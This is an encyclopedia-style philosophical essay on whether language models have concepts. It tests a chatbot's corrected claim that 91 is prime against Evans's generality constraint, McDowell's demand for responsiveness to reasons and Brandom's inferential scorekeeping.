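# Responsiveness to reasons as a test of whether AI systems have concepts

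## Two tests for having a concept

A concept is a component of thought. Someone who thinks that birds fly, for example, uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines them as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have one. On one account, it is enough, or nearly enough, that a thinker can combine the concept freely with others in new thoughts. Wilfrid Sellars, and later John McDowell and Robert Brandom, held that a thinker's states must also be responsive to reasons. The disagreement began in debates about human knowledge and perception. It now bears on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they change their answers when people argue with them.

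Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether 91 is a prime number, that is, a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. The chatbot answers that it is. The user objects that 7 times 13 makes 91, so 91 has other divisors. The chatbot replies that the user is right and that 91 is not prime after all. (The best current models would seldom slip on so small a number, but anyone can check the arithmetic.)

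A pupil who changed her answer at the same point would be using a concept of prime numbers, because she would see that the number cannot be prime if 7 divides it. The chatbot may have done something similar, or it may have apologized and reversed its answer because such text usually follows an objection. The transcript fits both explanations, and the further evidence needed to decide between them depends on what it is to have the concept.

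### Content with and without concepts

A state has content when it represents the world as being a certain way. The content is conceptual when the state represents the world through the use of concepts, as when someone judges that a cup is red. Content is nonconceptual when a person or system can have it without having the concepts used to describe it.

Colour perception is the usual example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, from *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), a person looks at two colour chips in neighbouring shades, red27 and red29. She can see that they differ, but she is no expert on colour and has no concept of either shade, so she can judge only that both chips are red. Her experience seems to represent more than she has concepts for. The British philosopher Gareth Evans, who brought the notion of nonconceptual content into this debate, asked whether people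 really have as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart.

McDowell answered that she does have a concept specific enough for the shade she sees, the one she expresses when she looks at the chip and says "that shade". Critics replied that a concept must be reusable once the sample has gone, and that people can tell apart far more shades than they can recognise a moment later. McDowell has reason to resist this objection, because he holds that an experience can justify a belief only if its content is conceptual.

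Sorting things into categories is not enough to show that a system has a concept either. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories of sound, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a hearer need not have any representation of /r/ that she could use in deliberate thinking. So if researchers found a state inside the chatbot that reliably differed between prime numbers and other numbers, they would have found a representation of something, but they still would not know whether the chatbot had the concept of a prime number.

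### The generality constraint

Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), requires more than sorting. Under this constraint, someone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G if she has the concept G, and that *b* is F if she can think about *b*.

Under the constraint, someone who can think that 91 is prime and that 12 is even must also be able to think that 91 is even and that 12 is prime. Three of these four thoughts are false, but she only needs to be able to entertain them, which for Evans means knowing what it would be for each to be true. A child who could attach "is prime" only to "91" would have learnt a response to one number. She would have a concept of primes if she could freely combine "is prime" with any number she can think about.

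How much the constraint demands depends on how one reads it. Evans limited it to predicates that suit their subjects, so a person who thinks that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that it might be an ideal that actual thinking only approximates. In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau point out that his wording leaves open what sort of ability is required and how far circumstances may have to change before the thinker exercises it, what counts as entertaining a thought, and which recombinations count and how many a thinker must manage. The constraint may exclude ordinary people if all three points are read strictly, and it requires almost nothing if they are all read loosely. *The Generality of Particular Thought* likewise argues against a strong version and for a weaker one.

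The second of these gaps matters most for a chatbot, which can easily write "12 is prime" or "91 is even". If entertaining a thought only requires producing and processing a well-formed sentence, the chatbot passes the test. But if it also requires knowing what would make the sentence true, new combinations do little to settle whether the chatbot has the concepts.

Even on the strict reading, the constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can have. It does not require her to do anything in particular when someone points out that 7 times 13 is 91.

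### The space of reasons

The second test comes from an argument about observation in Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), which attacked the idea that knowledge rests on observations that presuppose no other knowledge. Sellars considered a speaker who tends to say "This is green" when, and only when, she is looking at a green object in standard conditions. Others can infer from her remark that something green is there, so the remark has a certain authority, but a thermometer reading has as much. For the remark to express knowledge, Sellars argued, the speaker must also recognise its authority. She must know that such remarks are reliable signs of green things, and know which conditions are standard for telling colours. It follows that nobody can know that even one thing is green without knowing a good deal else.

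In section 36, Sellars concluded that, in general, when people call a state knowledge, they are placing it in the "logical space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it empirically. Two sections later he added that empirical knowledge is rational because it is a self-correcting enterprise, in which any claim can be questioned, though not all claims at once.

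Sellars's remark was about knowledge, and the chatbot that called 91 prime did not know that it was, but McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, explains why the remark applies more widely. Sellars also used the word "epistemic" for an object's looking red to someone and for a person's thinking of a celestial city, neither of which is a case of knowing. On McDowell's reading, describing any state as an exercise of concepts places it in the space of reasons. A thinker then has the concept of a prime number only if she can treat a divisor as a reason against calling a number prime, and can change her mind for that reason. McDowell argues from the way experience bears on belief, while Brandom argues from scorekeeping, the practice of tracking what each speaker in a conversation is committed to and entitled to say.

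McDowell's test depends largely on the phrase "for that reason". He allows that an animal running from a predator responds to something that is in fact a reason to run, but he holds that it cannot step back and ask whether it ought to. He reserves the word "conceptual" for thinkers who can, and he says openly that this is a choice of terminology. In his view, someone who credits the animal with a concept of danger makes no factual mistake. The disagreement between the two tests is therefore partly about terminology, but the difference between being moved by a circumstance and weighing it as a reason would remain however people used the word.

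### A capacity and a standing

Sellars's gloss on the space of reasons conflates rational responsiveness with answerability. Rational responsiveness is the capacity to form, keep and revise one's states because of the reasons for and against them. Answerability is the standing a person has when others may properly ask her for reasons and correct her, whether or not she responds well. In her work on belief, the philosopher Grace Helton draws a related distinction between the claim that beliefs do respond to evidence and the claim that they ought to.

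The treasurer of a tennis club tells the members that the accounts balance. A member shows him an unpaid invoice that he left out. He agrees that it is genuine but keeps saying that the accounts balance, because he cannot bear to have made a mistake. On this matter he does not respond to the reason in front of him. The members may still demand an explanation, and they hold his failure against him. Nobody would treat a faulty thermometer this way; they would recalibrate it or throw it out.

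The treasurer presumably weighs reasons well enough in the rest of his life, and the members may hold him answerable partly because of that. So the example shows that a person can be answerable for a claim while failing to respond to the reasons against it, but not that something with no capacity to respond to reasons could be answerable for anything.

The exchange about 91 raises two questions. The first is whether the chatbot responded to the divisor as a reason. This question is about the chatbot's capacities, and experiments can address it. The second is whether the chatbot was the sort of thing that owed the user a justification, and measuring its answers cannot settle that alone.

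### How language models work and how people correct them

A language model is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another along connections, each with a numerical weight. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model computes how probable each possible next token is, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" will probably score highest. To write an answer, the system adds a probable token to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in, and repeats. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes the first stage of training, pretraining, as running this prediction task over text that often amounts to trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

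A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of requests paired with good responses, and then on people's rankings of its responses, so that it favours answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. They also train the most advanced models to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Each step becomes input for what follows, so the model can solve problems that require more successive steps than a single pass through the network can handle. This improvement does not show that the chain of thought gives the real grounds for the answer.

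People can correct such a system in two ways. When a user objects that 7 times 13 is 91, the objection joins the sequence from which the model computes its reply. The weights don't change, so another user who asks about 91 in a new conversation may get the original mistake. (A service may save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, but these also reach the model as text.) Developers can instead gather examples of the mistake and train the model again, which changes the weights and makes the error less likely for everyone. The user's objection is a reason, and the model receives it as input. In retraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights, and the developers' reason for wanting the change need not appear anywhere in what the model processes.

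Sellars's account suggests that a model's abilities are not excluded from the space of reasons just because they come from training. Jones, the speaker in his example, can give reasons today because of a long history of acquiring verbal habits, even though none of the episodes in that history had to count as knowledge when it happened. But Sellars also required Jones to be able to cite particular past cases now as evidence that his colour reports are reliable, and it is far from obvious what in a language model would correspond to remembering such cases.

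### What the training objective leaves open

Goldstein and Levinstein try to answer the objection that language models do not represent the world because their makers trained them only to predict the next word. If the objection were right, the chatbot could have no thought about 91 to withdraw, and there would be no need to test whether it has concepts.

Millière and Buckner call this style of argument the redescription fallacy, and they find two mistakes in it. The first is to overlook post-training, which optimises a model for things besides prediction. The second is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. An objective determines what training rewards, but not how the network does it. A network could predict the token after "7 times 13 is" by having stored that string or by multiplying, and training would reward both equally on that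 one sentence.

Researchers trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello using only transcripts of moves, without ever showing it a board. Later work found that the state of the board could nonetheless be read from the network's internal activity. When researchers altered that activity to flip one square, the network's next move changed to fit the rules on the altered board. Further studies suggest that the network relies on a large collection of local rules, some of them in conflict, rather than on a single consistent method. The experiment still shows that a system trained only to predict can form representations. It does not establish that the network has concepts, since an internal map of the board might have only nonconceptual content.

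Training is also relevant, since the data and the objective plausibly limit what a model can learn. Mathematicians have also proved limits on what the usual network design can compute under given constraints. Good answers can mislead too. Millière and Buckner stress the distinction between performance, how a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. Models that solve advanced mathematical problems have failed on slight variations of the old trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers, which suggests that familiar wording sometimes determines their answers.

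The model's withdrawal in the exchange about 91 is also weak evidence of anything beyond recall. Teachers often use 91 as an example of a number that looks prime but is not, so a model has very likely been trained on the correction in nearly the user's words. A user could get better evidence by multiplying two large primes for the occasion and seeing whether the model can check the product and conclude for itself that the number is not prime.

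## McDowell on concepts and answerability to reasons

If a model multiplied two unfamiliar primes and then answered that the product was not prime, it would have done more than recall a correction. McDowell would still ask whether the calculation was the model's reason for its answer or only caused it. That distinction is central to *Mind and World* (1994), which grew out of lectures he gave in 1991. The book is mainly about perception. In it, McDowell asks how a person's thinking can be about the world at all, a question that comes before whether what she thinks amounts to knowledge.

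### The argument of *Mind and World*

Jane sees that it is raining and concludes that she will need her umbrella. Bob believes that someone is chasing him, because he has just had an injection of a hallucinogenic drug. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, uses these cases to separate two ways of explaining a belief. The visible rain is Jane's reason for believing what she does. The drug explains Bob's belief, but it is not his reason for it. McDowell's argument concerns what experience must be like if it gives people reasons, as it gives Jane one. It has four steps:

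1. Experience must place a rational constraint on thought about the world.
2. A state can justify a belief only if it has conceptual content.
3. So experience has conceptual content.
4. A capacity counts as conceptual only if its possessor can also exercise it in active, self-critical thinking.

McDowell explained the demand for a rational constraint in a 1999 lecture at Münster, published with the discussion that followed in *Reason and Nature* (Willaschek 2000). A thought is correct or incorrect depending on how things are. McDowell argues that this makes sense only if thinking is answerable, at least in part, to the impressions the world makes on a thinker's senses. He means answerability to the facts, which doesn't require anyone else to be there to ask for a reason.

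McDowell's restriction to conceptual content comes from his view of justification. Pietroski (1996), reviewing the book, quotes McDowell's claim that something can warrant a judgement only through relations such as implication or making probable, and that these relations hold between exercises of concepts. For example, the fact that it is raining makes it probable that Jane will get wet, but a bare sensation of grey doesn't imply anything or make anything probable. So if Jane's experience gives her a reason, it must already have a content she could believe, namely that it is raining.

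The last step is a separate claim about what a conceptual capacity is. McDowell follows Immanuel Kant in starting from judgement, which is making up one's mind about how things are. Judging is free in the sense that a thinker is responsible for it, and she has a standing obligation to examine her grounds. Jane must therefore be able to use her concept of rain when wondering whether the water on the window comes from a neighbour's hose.

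Perception does not look free in this way, since Jane cannot decide to see dry weather. McDowell answers that her experience draws her conceptual capacities into operation without her exercising them. Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter, who took part in the Münster discussion, compared this to a film hero so well trained in martial arts that the mere presence of a villain sets off the same skills he uses when he chooses to fight. Jane also remains free to reject what she sees. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them, but that person need not believe they are unequal.

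### The Myth of the Given

Sellars called a family of mistakes the "Myth of the Given". Of these, McDowell is most concerned with the idea that something without conceptual content can justify a belief. The idea is tempting because people defending a belief eventually run out of other beliefs to cite, and it seems that they can then point to raw experience.

McDowell compares such an experience to a dent in a wax tablet. An investigator who worked out from the dent's shape what had made it would have a reason for a belief about the cause. But the dent alone gives nobody a reason for anything. The investigator's reason would be a fact about the dent, which she can think about and reason from.

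A bare impact can at most excuse a belief. In *Mind and World*, McDowell gives the example of a woman whom a tornado drops in a place from which she has been banished. She is not to blame for being there, but the tornado did not give her a right to be there. Similarly, Bob is not at fault for thinking that someone is chasing him, but he has no justification for thinking it.

Philosophers who see this problem may conclude that only beliefs can justify beliefs, a view called coherentism. But if nothing outside a person's beliefs gives her a reason to change them, it is hard to see how they answer to the world, and the Given looks attractive again. McDowell calls this back-and-forth a "seesaw". Wright (1996), in *Human Nature?*, explains how McDowell traces it to a modern picture of nature. If science describes a natural world without meaning, and experience is a natural process, then experience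 has no content and cannot give anyone a reason.

### Second nature

McDowell gets off the seesaw by holding that a natural event can also be a reason. He agrees that explaining a belief by the reasons for it differs from explaining an event by the laws of physics, but he does not conclude that only the second kind of explanation deals with nature. Human beings normally learn a language as they grow up, and in doing so they acquire what he calls, after Aristotle, a second nature, a set of capacities that are natural to them though not innate. In *Mind and World* he describes language as a store of accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what. A child who learns a language comes to recognise reasons, and this changes her experiences.

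McDowell's modest aim in this account is to show that responsiveness to reasons is not supernatural, without explaining it in terms that physics or biology could supply. Macdonald, in *The Two Natures*, quotes him comparing its development to that of secondary sexual characteristics, since both are part of normal human maturation.

Macdonald doubts that second nature lies outside natural science. Biologists explain a heart or a wing by its function, meaning what earlier ones did that helped their bearers reproduce. Such explanations do not simply cite laws, and they allow for failure, since a heart that does not pump is defective. Macdonald also counts the reinforcement of behaviour as a form of selection, and he thinks explanations of this kind might extend to the norms of reasoning. He expects McDowell to object that defective hearts and unjustified beliefs fail by different standards.

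McDowell has since conceded part of the criticism. He says his book wrongly gave the impression that every explanation cites either natural laws or reasons. He still holds that explanation by reasons is unlike any other kind.

### Whether experience has to justify belief

Donald Davidson accepted that bare sensations cannot justify beliefs, but he denied that experience needs to justify them. In his words, "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". On this view the rain causes Jane to believe that it is raining, and her other beliefs supply whatever justification she has. (Brandom also leaves experience with a merely causal part, within his own account of observation.)

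Davidson did not think this cut belief off from the world. He argued that anyone who interprets a thinker's words must find her mostly right about her surroundings, so most beliefs are true. McDowell replies that this argument comes too late to reassure us. If a brain in a vat received electrical signals in place of ordinary sensations, Davidson's followers would interpret it as having mostly true beliefs about its electronic environment. McDowell objects that people would then have a weaker grip on what they themselves believe than they supposed.

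Pietroski thinks this reply is too quick. Davidson had a detailed account on which having thoughts consists in being interpretable in this way. If that account is right, an interpretable thinker is already in contact with the world, and demanding further contact begs the question.

In the Münster lecture, McDowell also objects that Davidson tells people to give up the natural thought that belief must answer to experience, without explaining why it attracted them. McDowell himself rejects a different assumption, that natural events cannot give reasons, and he claims to explain its appeal by showing how people came to confuse nature with the subject matter of natural science. This is a reason to prefer his diagnosis, but it does not show that Davidson was wrong.

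### Whether only conceptual content can justify

Evans held instead that experience gives people reasons although its content is nonconceptual, and that a person exercises concepts only when she moves from experience to judgement. McDowell objected that a thinker could not revise the link between such an experience and her judgement, so the link would be causal and not rational. Pietroski answers that rational people must be ready to revise their judgements about how things are, but need not be ready to revise those about how things seem. Someone who has an experience with nonconceptual content can still decide that appearances are deceptive.

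Christopher Peacocke tried to show in detail how nonconceptual content could justify a judgement. In a 1992 book, he considered a person who judges that an object is square. Her experience represents the object as being a certain way and is correct only if the object is that way. When her vision is working properly and nothing unusual interferes, an object she experiences this way will be square. According to Peacocke, that makes her judgement rational.

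McDowell replied that this shows only that the judgement is likely to be true, not that the experience is the person's own reason for it. A skilled cyclist leans into a bend at the right angle, and a physicist can explain why it is right, but that explanation is not the cyclist's reason for leaning. McDowell requires that people be able to state their reasons, if only by saying "because it looks that way". Pietroski thinks this ties reasons too closely to speech. People who can state their reasons for many judgements may make others on grounds they cannot state, and perhaps they could not have learnt to state any reasons without making such judgements.

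Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, also argues that phrases such as "that shape" cannot capture everything in experience. Someone needs the general concept of a shape to use the concept *that shape*, but it is implausible that she needs it to see things as having particular shapes. Similarly, a listener who hears a clarinet for the first time may think "That's beautiful", meaning its timbre, the quality that distinguishes it from an oboe playing the same note. He may acquire the concept of timbre only afterwards, partly because of what he heard. Peacocke concludes that experience has a content that makes such concepts available and so cannot consist of them. If he is right about this, and about his further claim that such experiences can make judgements rational, then step 2 is false.

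Heck (2000), in *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, grants that some versions of Evans's idea are vulnerable to McDowell's objections but argues that another version is not. Heck also separates two meanings of "conceptual". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he points out that the requirement to have certain concepts to be in a given state is a condition on the person and does not settle what kind of content the state has.

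Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* begins with the natural thought that seeing that a cup is yellow, like believing it, relates a person to the proposition that the cup is yellow. If experience and belief share a content in this way, the experience can support the belief, as McDowell's view of justification requires. This leaves open whether the person who sees the cup must have the concept of yellow. McDowell treats sharing a content with belief and requiring concepts as the same thing. In a passage quoted in Byrne's *Perception and conceptual content* (2013), he equates having conceptual content with involving "spontaneity", Kant's term for the faculty of active thinking. He can defend this equation only by insisting that a perceiver's reason for a belief must be one she could examine for herself. His argument then depends much more on this requirement of self-critical thinking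 than on any general truth about what can justify a belief.

Step 3 raises a further difficulty, which Pietroski illustrates with a dog that has two names, Fido and Rex. Someone who does not know this can believe that Fido barks without believing that Rex barks, so on McDowell's view of content these are two different thoughts. Yet there is only one barking dog, so if experience simply takes in how the world is, it is unclear how it could take in one thought and not the other.

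### The revision of 2008

In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), McDowell gave up two of his earlier assumptions. He had assumed that an experience must have propositional content, the kind that a whole sentence expresses, and that its content must include everything the experience enables a person to know without inference.

Suppose a birdwatcher sees a cardinal and knows at once what it is. On the earlier view, the concept of a cardinal has to be part of the content of her experience. On the later view, her experience presents the bird, with its colour and shape, and her ability to recognise cardinals lets her know that it is one. A novice beside her might have the same experience without knowing what kind of bird it is.

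Browning (2019), in *McDowell and the Contents of Intuition*, explains the revision as a response to critics, especially Charles Travis. McDowell now distinguishes the "intuitional" content of experience from the "discursive" content of judgements. He still counts intuitional content as conceptual, because a thinker could pick out any part of it and use it in a judgement. Browning also criticises the new account.

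In *McDowell's new conceptualism and the difference between chickens, colours and cardinals*, Gersel, Jensen and Thaning argue that the revision is incompatible with the main argument of *Mind and World*, because that argument relied on a model of justification that the new kind of perceptual knowledge does not fit. For example, if an experience that doesn't involve the concept of a cardinal can entitle someone to judge that a bird is a cardinal, McDowell has to explain why an experience that doesn't involve the concept of red could not entitle her to judge that it is red. He can still appeal to what the perceiver is able to do with her experience in thought, but that brings back the demand for self-critical thinking.

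### Responding to a reason as such

An antelope that runs from a lion does what makes sense in its situation. McDowell grants that it is in some sense justified in taking itself to be in danger, much like a woman who sees a vehicle bearing down on her. But he says that only the woman responds to a reason "as such", because only she could step back from her inclination to jump aside.

She doesn't have to step back from her inclination and assess it every time she acts, and she shouldn't when a van is approaching. But if she saw that she was watching a film of a van, she could feel the same inclination and decide that it gave her no reason to move. McDowell says that because she can do this, it is up to her whether to act, while the antelope's flight is only the outcome of forces in its nature.

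He holds that language makes this distance possible. A person who can say how things are can step back from a fact and consider what it supports. Saying how things are already involves responding to reasons for belief. McDowell thinks these reasons have no counterpart in the lives of other animals, though reasons for action do, since an animal's goals and awareness of its surroundings shape what it does.

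Critics object that the account denies animals too much. Peacocke argues that humans can share some of the content of their experience with creatures that have no concepts. If a cat and its owner can both see a door as open, it is odd to deny that the cat has experiences. Peacocke also considered the Autonomy Thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it, on which a creature could represent the world without having any concepts.

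McDowell answers that he never meant to deny that a dog sees objects, or that a cat knows where its prey is. In *Mind and World*, he reserves the word "experience" for the solution to a problem that only rational animals have, namely how a mind that is free to decide what to think can be constrained by the world. A dog lacks that freedom, so the problem does not arise for it. This answers the charge that he makes animals into machines, but it does not explain why a cat and its owner, looking at the same door, should be in different kinds of states. Susan Hurley goes further than Peacocke and holds that some animals act for reasons.

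Infants pose a slightly different problem, because they become rational. If a child needs concepts to experience the world, and needs experience to learn concepts, it is hard to see how she could begin. McDowell can point to abilities that infants share with other animals, such as following another person's gaze and learning that hidden objects continue to exist. These abilities are part of first nature, and upbringing builds on them. He gives no detailed account of how infants become rational, and he regards the wish for a philosophical one as a symptom of the anxiety his book was meant to cure.

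### People with diminished rationality

Tumulty thinks people who reach adulthood without mastering a language are a harder case than animals or infants. Someone capable of experience in McDowell's sense must be able to offer what she sees as a reason and have some grasp of herself as having one point of view among others. Some people with severe impairments lack these abilities, so McDowell's theory seems to imply that they do not experience the world as other people do.

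Such people usually live with others who talk and respond to them, but Tumulty argues that this company cannot count in their favour in McDowell's theory, even though he describes second nature as something people acquire in human company. What matters for McDowell is whether a person's upbringing has changed what she herself can do. A family might treat a relative's words as conversation when she is only repeating sounds, and might respond so skilfully that a visitor would notice this before they did.

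A defender of McDowell can reply that rational capacity comes in degrees. Tumulty notes that nobody fully has one of the abilities involved unless she more or less has the others, and that a person can be at home in the space of reasons without being an expert at giving reasons. A woman who can explain why she wants her coat but cannot weigh the reports of two witnesses would then have some of the capacity. This reply works well for people with limited language but much less well for those with none, and it makes the boundary between humans and other animals more gradual than McDowell allows.

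### Applying the argument to language models

McDowell's argument is about people and other animals. He does not extend it to language models himself, and he might object to doing so. If it is extended, whether a model has concepts depends mainly on whether it meets his demand for self-critical thinking. This is true both of models that receive only text and of those that also receive images.

The training text or the current conversation might substitute for experience in a text-only model. The training text is the weaker candidate, because training changes the model's weights without presenting anything to the model as true. In a conversation, by contrast, a user can object that 7 times 13 is 91. This objection comes from outside the model, conflicts with what the model has written, and affects the reply.

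The objection has conceptual content for the user, who wrote it to make a point. The same sentence scratched into McDowell's wax tablet would not give the tablet a reason for anything. For the objection to be the model's reason, the model must process it using capacities that it could also use to assess whether the objection is sound. So we have to decide whether the model can think critically about what it receives before we can decide whether its input has the right kind of content.

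Thought about the weather raises a further problem, because Jane can look out of the window, while a text-only model has only what people have written about rain. If experience must constrain all thought about the world, the model's sentences about rain do not express thoughts about rain. Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) similarly argue, though on different grounds, that patterns in text carry only part of the meaning of language, and that conscious experience also plays a part when people speak.

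A follower of Davidson need not exclude the model on this ground, because Davidson does not require that experience justify anything. The follower does have to say what the model's sentences are about, and the brain in the vat shows how strange the answer could be. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, holds that such models construct a representational world within themselves and do not refer to the world outside. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson's work to argue against her that the models act in the one world everybody shares.

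This problem mostly doesn't arise for arithmetic. McDowell's claim about experience concerns empirical thought, and one can work out whether 91 is prime without observing the world. A model's lack of senses is therefore no direct objection to crediting it with the concept of a prime number. A strict follower of McDowell could still object that one can have concepts only as part of a system that one keeps adjusting to experience.

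Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, come closer to perception. In a common design, one part converts a picture into lists of numbers, which the model processes together with the words. If a user shows such a model a photograph of a red cup, its answer depends on light that the cup reflected and not only on someone's description. If the model has experiences at all, Peacocke could allow that they have nonconceptual content and still make the answer rational. McDowell denies that states with nonconceptual content justify anything, though he accepts that they may be among the causes of human experience. He could place the numbers that encode the picture in the same category.

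A camera therefore allows a better test, though it does not settle whether the model has the concept. Suppose the user adds that a red lamp was shining on the cup. A person with the concept of red can say that the cup looks red and still doubt that it is, because she understands how the lamp bears on the judgement. She would not change her mind on hearing that the cup was expensive. If a model reliably made this distinction with unfamiliar objects and lighting, that would be some evidence that it was weighing what it was told.

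McDowell's sympathisers could still suspect that the model was parroting. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Tumulty argues that it makes no sense to accept that someone takes full part in human conversation and still wonder whether she has a mind, but that we can reasonably doubt a particular performance if we have a specific reason to. We have such reasons with language models, including the amount of human reasoning in their training text and their failures on slightly altered puzzles. Further tests can strengthen or weaken such doubts.

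## Brandom on concepts and inferential commitments

In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom (2015) compares a parrot that has learnt to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees something red with a person who says the same words in the same situations. The parrot may be just as reliable as the person, but Brandom, like Sellars, thinks reliability is not enough for having a concept. A motion detector reliably turns on a porch light when something large moves past, but it has no concepts.

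In Brandom's view, the person differs because she has made a claim. Her claim that the cup in front of her is red is a reason to conclude that it is coloured and that it isn't green, and she may have to give reasons for the claim if someone asks how she knows. Brandom identifies the content of a claim with this role in reasoning, a position known as inferentialism. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, describes understanding an utterance as knowing what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it.

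Brandom holds that the content of empirical concepts depends on reliable responses to the world, such as the parrot's response to red things, as well as on inference. He makes an exception only for the most abstract parts of mathematics. A model that receives only text is therefore in roughly the opposite position to the parrot with the word "red". It can state many of the things that follow from something's being red, but it never says "red" in response to a red thing.

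### Material inference

Someone who knows that California is west of New York can conclude that New York is east of California. The Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) gives this as an example of a material inference, one that is good because of what its words mean rather than its logical form. A logician could make it formally valid by adding a premise relating "west" and "east". Sellars and Brandom think the inference is already complete without that premise, which only states a rule that speakers follow in practice. If every inference needed its rule as a premise, the longer argument would need another premise stating its own rule, and so on.

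Brandom sees logical words as tools for stating rules of inference. People who infer "the streets are wet" from "it is raining" treat the inference as good, but they cannot say so until they have the word "if". Once they can say "if it is raining, the streets are wet", someone can disagree, perhaps because the streets are covered.

Many material inferences depend on what else is true. Redness is a reason to think that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry is unripe, because blackberries turn red before they turn black. So nobody could write down the consequences of "it is red" once and for all, since they depend on which other claims come with it.

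### Commitments, entitlements and the score

A speaker who makes a claim commits herself to it and to whatever follows from it, including consequences she has not noticed. In Brandom's example, every yacht in the harbour is a sloop. Someone who says that the *John B.* is in the harbour is committed to its being a sloop, even if she has never wondered what kind of boat it is.

An entitlement is a speaker's right to a commitment, and she can defend or lose that right. A red sky at sunset entitles a sailor to say that tomorrow will be fine, but it doesn't commit him to saying so, since he may also have noticed the barometer falling. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. Someone who says that he will work in his office all day tomorrow and also that he will drive a friend to the airport in the afternoon is committed to both claims but entitled to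 neither.

In Brandom's scorekeeping, when someone makes a claim, the listener adds it to the speaker's commitments, along with everything she thinks it commits him to. She then adds whatever it entitles him to, and finally removes his entitlement to anything incompatible with his commitments. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, pictures her with a notebook that has a page for each speaker, with commitments in one column and entitlements in the other.

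Suppose that Ana and Ben are picking fruit along a path, and Ana holds up a berry. Ben happens to know that the village school owns all the raspberries there. This is how he would keep Ana's page:

| Move | Ana's commitments | Ana's entitlements |
|---|---|---|
| Ana claims that the berry is a raspberry | raspberry; the school's | raspberry; the school's |
| Ana adds that it is red | raspberry; the school's; red | raspberry; the school's; red; ripe |
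| Ana concludes that it is ripe | raspberry; the school's; red; ripe | raspberry; the school's; red; ripe |
| Ben looks closer and objects that it is a blackberry and unripe | raspberry; the school's; red; ripe | red |
| Ana withdraws her claims that it is a raspberry and that it is ripe | red | red; blackberry; unripe |

Ana's first claim commits her to the berry's belonging to the school, although she has no idea who owns it. Her second entitles her to say that the berry is ripe before she has said so. Ben's objection then leaves all her commitments in place and removes most of her entitlements. In this position she is open to criticism, because Brandom's rules let others sanction a speaker who has commitments without being entitled to them. (The club treasurer who ignored the unpaid invoice never gets out of this position.)

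Ana could have defended her claim with a reason, such as that a label on the plant read "raspberry", or referred Ben to the gardener who told her. Instead she withdraws it, which also removes the commitment about the school that she hadn't noticed. Her claims no longer conflict with Ben's, so she may repeat his on his authority. Ana also keeps a page on Ben and can keep one on herself. Her record of the first move would be shorter than Ben's because she doesn't know about the school.

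If the chatbot that called 91 prime was making a claim, the user's remark about 7 and 13 was an objection to it, like Ben's. Whether a model can undertake a commitment at all is a separate question. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Brandom's terms to language models and concludes that they contribute to conversations without taking part in the game of giving reasons.

### What the score leaves out

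MacFarlane points out that, although Brandom's theory is about inference, nothing in the notebook records that anyone has inferred anything. Suppose Tom says that an apple is ripe and, when challenged, answers that it is a Winesap and it is red. A scorekeeper who thinks these facts support his claim will give him back his entitlement, even if he was guessing and saw no connection between the facts and ripeness.

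McDowell cared about whether a thinker changes her mind *for that reason*, which Brandom's score doesn't measure. A chatbot might find the right words to defend an answer it had reached in an entirely different way, and still get a perfect score. The score therefore measures how well a speaker meets the demands she is answerable to, more than her rational responsiveness. Brandom could reply that anyone who plays the game must also keep score on others, and that a player who never saw what supported what would soon make mistakes that others would notice. This seems right about Tom, whose luck would run out after a few more questions, but it is less clear for a system that has absorbed an enormous number of good answers.

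MacFarlane also asks what a commitment is. Brandom compares it to a strike in baseball, and MacFarlane develops the comparison. People understand a strike by knowing what counts as one and what happens to a batter who has three, and a strike is not itself a duty to do anything. A commitment can't be a duty to assert everything that follows from a claim, since the asserting would never end.

### Entailment defined by incompatibility

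Brandom also uses incompatibility to define a strict kind of consequence. One claim entails another when everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. If I(p) is the set of claims incompatible with p, then:

p entails q if and only if I(q) ⊆ I(p)

Let p be "this coin is copper" and q be "this coin conducts electricity". "This coin is an insulator" and "this coin is made entirely of glass" both rule out q, and they also rule out p. If everything that rules out q also rules out p, then p entails q. But q does not entail p, because "this coin is silver" rules out p but not q, so it belongs to I(p) but not to I(q).

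Entailments of this kind also hold in imagined cases. A wooden button would conduct electricity if it were copper. Brandom's example is a pet octopus, who would be a vertebrate if she were a mammal.

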